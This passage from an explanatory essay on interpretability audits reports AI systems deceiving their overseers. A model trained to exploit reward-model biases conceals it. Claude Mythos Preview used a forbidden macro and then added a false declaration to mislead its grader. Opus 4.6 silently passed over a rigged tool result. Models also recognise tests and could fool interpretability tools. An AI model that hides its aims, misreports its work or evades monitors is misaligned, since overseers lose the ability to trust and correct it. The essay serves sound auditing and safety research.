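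Networks mix many concepts in the same neurons, and the methods for separating them make errors and miss things. Researchers have no true account of a network to check their explanations against. A model also seems to have, alongside its tidy mechanisms, a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns that no one has catalogued. Nanda's most important objection is that an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception can't tell whether none exists or she missed it. It isn't clear whether she would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to rule one out. A capable model might also learn to organise its computation in ways that make the tools give misleading results.

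One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Nanda answered that the reconstructed part could still carry unwanted behaviour in its exact numerical values, and that many pieces that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways. Another reader doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a network it covers.

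A better reply to Nanda is that some dangers may not show up in a model's test answers. Tests cover only some of the inputs a model will meet, so a safe model and a dangerous one could give identical answers in every test and differ only on other inputs. No analysis of the test answers could then tell them apart. This is a good argument for studying a model's internals, but it doesn't show that doing so will work.

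Nanda would still use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, together with methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the model concludes it isn't being tested, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", small classifiers that need little enough computing to run on everything a model does. Suppose a model produces a million messages, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe catches 99 per cent of the deceptive ones but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 messages, of which 99 are deceptive. One flag isn't reason enough to shut down a model, but a slower and more careful check now has to cover 10,100 messages instead of a million. Nanda would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent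 confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei wants a tool that finds most problems, whereas Nanda asks whether interpretability can be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people. He tentatively suggests a standard of a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. A scan that found 80 per cent of serious faults would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. They do disagree about how far the research is likely to get, which can't be settled by argument in advance.

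### Choosing problems with measurable results

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointment with the results of such work, including the team's own, as one reason. Another is that most existing techniques struggle with what now matters most, such as large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length.

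The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged its progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned far more by testing a prediction about a task. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly did not.

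It therefore recommends starting with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, choosing a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where subtracting one vector revealed that a safety test had stopped working, without requiring a complete account of the network. This partly answers Amodei, because it suggests developers can benefit from interpretability long before they have anything like an MRI. It also fits Nanda's doubts, since the method isn't presented as a way to find everything.

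*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly agrees with the approach, but objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real goal. In the team's own example, Anthropic's alignment tests were measurable tasks, and the score of 0 per cent looked like success. Researchers caught the problem because the result was suspiciously good, but they might have mistaken a misleading fall from 8 per cent to 5 for ordinary progress.

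*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection: interpretability work judged against less resource-intensive behavioural methods survives because it outperforms them, whether or not it leads to any understanding. Like David Bau's defence of curiosity, this is a reason for some researchers to keep studying how networks work. But the team has in mind a developer who must decide about a release next month, and the objection is of little help to her.

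### Searching for a planted aim

Auditing experiments give the most direct evidence about whether interpretability can reveal hidden aims. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim, and others try to discover it. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw and several "blue teams" investigated. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. The others must have succeeded without the tools' help, so the exercise shows that the tools can contribute, but not how much.

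Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model for this kind of experiment in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it to test their translations. Its trainers started with a small Claude model, Haiku 3.5, and gave it invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how the model puts chocolate into every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. An auditor succeeds only by finding the motive behind these behaviors, which is to please the reward model.

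The auditor in the 2026 experiment was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target, search its training data and use different internal tools. Auditors that could read the translations found the motive more often than those that couldn't, even without access to the training data. Typically, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found a translation identifying it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to everything else.

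Dubach puts the success rate with translations at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times the rate of the baselines. The auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even though the model was small and its single planted motive had produced dozens of odd habits to notice. Given this result, Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 looks very ambitious.

In some conditions, a much simpler strategy, keyword search, worked best. Agents that could search only the early training documents tended to search for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the translations added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. A developer has her own model's training data, so better search tools might help her more than better tools for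 examining the network, though a search can only find an aim that some document describes.

There are two reasons to be careful about the result for translations. First, another language model graded the auditors' reports, and the researchers changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the target. The change was reasonable, because they had found that the old instructions undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools that provide it. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned from the Oxford documents and might have been partly repeating what it knew. *Interpretability Is Becoming Increasingly Uninterpretable* warns that a verbaliser is powerful enough to add information that isn't in the activity it is describing. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target was computing at that moment, but not to one who only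 wants to find the motive.

The translations differed by layer, which is some evidence that the activity mattered. Translations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. A developer who had chosen the later layer could have concluded that the biases had no common motive.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a broader test than a single planted motive. In *AuditBench*, they released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked directly, and varied the training methods so that an auditing tool couldn't succeed just by detecting the traces of one method. They also built an auditing agent that can use different tools,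 which lets them compare tools that examine a model's internals with questioning on the same models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they might also be able to tell whether a model has recognised a test by showing it the finished conversation and asking whether the conversation came from a test. But the model might then notice clues that hadn't affected its original answer, and it might not reply honestly. The verbaliser receives the activity at a single token, so it has less opportunity to work out the answer afresh.

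### What developers found before release

Developers have also begun using internal analysis on models they intend to release, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The interpretability section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the model's internal representations changed during training and what happened when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

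In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool helped researchers find the cause of a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the tool's translations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation without requiring them to trust the tool.

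In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Deception appeared in the translations only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, also showed that the earlier calculation affected the answer more than the tool's result did.

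More troublingly, the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that the model had used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) in a training exercise despite instructions not to. The model then added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't used one. The translations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

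In all three cases, the researchers could see something odd in the output: Russian text, a missing discrepancy or a false declaration. The internal analysis helped them understand it. That is valuable because developers need to know whether the cause is bad data or a tendency to deceive, but explaining visible behavior is easier than finding an aim that has left no outward sign. Detecting that a model recognizes a test without saying so comes closer to that harder task, but the researchers who did this knew what they were looking for.

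These findings support only limited judgements about release. After the language-switching case, a developer could correct the data and retest the model. After the Sonnet 4.5 result, she should no longer count a score of 0 per cent as evidence that the model is safe. Whether 8 per cent is acceptable depends on what the model did in those cases and how much harm it could do in use. She could not conclude from any of the analyses that the model had no hidden aims.

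### From planted flaws to natural ones

A tool that repeatedly misses planted flaws gives a developer little reason to trust it to find natural ones. A tool's success at finding planted flaws is harder to interpret, because they may be unusually easy to find.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) subtracts a model's parameters before fine-tuning from those after it, and keeps only the strongest direction of change. This isolates the planted behaviour because fine-tuning produces concentrated changes. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely, and the developer would have no earlier version of the model without that aim to compare against.

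The model with the Oxford documents was also convenient to audit because its motive had a name. The documents described reward-model biases at length, so the verbaliser had a ready phrase to produce and an auditor could search for it. If a model developed an aim that no document described, a translation might mention only the aim's separate effects.

Questioning may also work better on planted flaws than on real ones. A reader of Nanda's essay observed that simple methods, such as writing the start of a confession and letting the model continue it, had done very well in experiments. But the researchers had done little to polish those models' answers. Companies work much harder to make commercial models sound friendly and harmless, which could teach the models to say the right things whatever their aims. Internal tools might therefore have a bigger advantage over questioning on commercial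 models than on experimental ones. AuditBench trains its models not to confess, which makes them more realistic in this respect, but its 56 experimental models still haven't been through everything a commercial model has.

Auditors in these games usually know that there is something to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told their auditors to identify the cause of the target's misalignment. A developer examining a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim, so a tool that always indicated one would be useless to her, even though it would do well in the game. To measure false alarms, researchers also need to include models without hidden problems and not tell the auditors, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they tested heat maps.

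### How much is a clean result worth?

If an audit uncovers a hidden aim, the developer can often check it by other means, such as searching the training data. If it uncovers nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found an aim that was there. Let $p$ be the chance of a hidden aim before the audit and $d$ the detection rate, the share of such aims that the audit finds. Assume for simplicity that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

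$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

The table gives the results for two starting points.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim, if it was 10% before | Chance of a hidden aim, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With a detection rate of 15 per cent, a clean audit hardly lowers the estimated chance of a fault. The developer in the earlier example starts from a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault and should release her model only if the chance is below about 5 per cent. A clean audit justifies the release if the detection rate is above 55 per cent. Without knowing the rate, she can't tell whether the audit should affect her decision.

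She could estimate the detection rate by planting flaws. Suppose her auditors find 18 out of 20. The best estimate is then 90 per cent, but with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Even the low end is enough for her purposes, provided that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If her auditors would find natural flaws only half as often, the rate is 45 per cent and a clean audit leaves a 5.8 per cent chance of a fault, so she should hold the model back. Planting more flaws of the same kind would make the 90 per cent estimate more precise, but she still wouldn't know whether natural flaws are harder to find.

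Someone deciding on the public's behalf, who puts the harm from a faulty model ten times higher, would need the chance of a fault to be below 0.5 per cent, which requires a detection rate above 95.5 per cent. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, auditors would have to find about 66 planted flaws in a row. A perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would fall just short. Those models also have only 14 behaviours among them, so they aren't independent trials. If an auditor who can find a behaviour in one model can find it in every model that has it, a perfect score establishes a detection rate of only about 81 per cent.

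Combining tools can raise the detection rate, as Nanda hopes, but only if they miss different flaws. Suppose questioning finds 60 of every 100 hidden aims and a probe finds 50. If their failures are unrelated, together they find 80. The total stays at 60 if the probe finds only aims that questioning also finds, and rises to 100 if the probe finds all 40 that questioning misses. A developer therefore needs to know which flaws each tool finds as well as how many, because a probe with a lower detection rate can be more useful if it finds the aims that questioning can't reveal.
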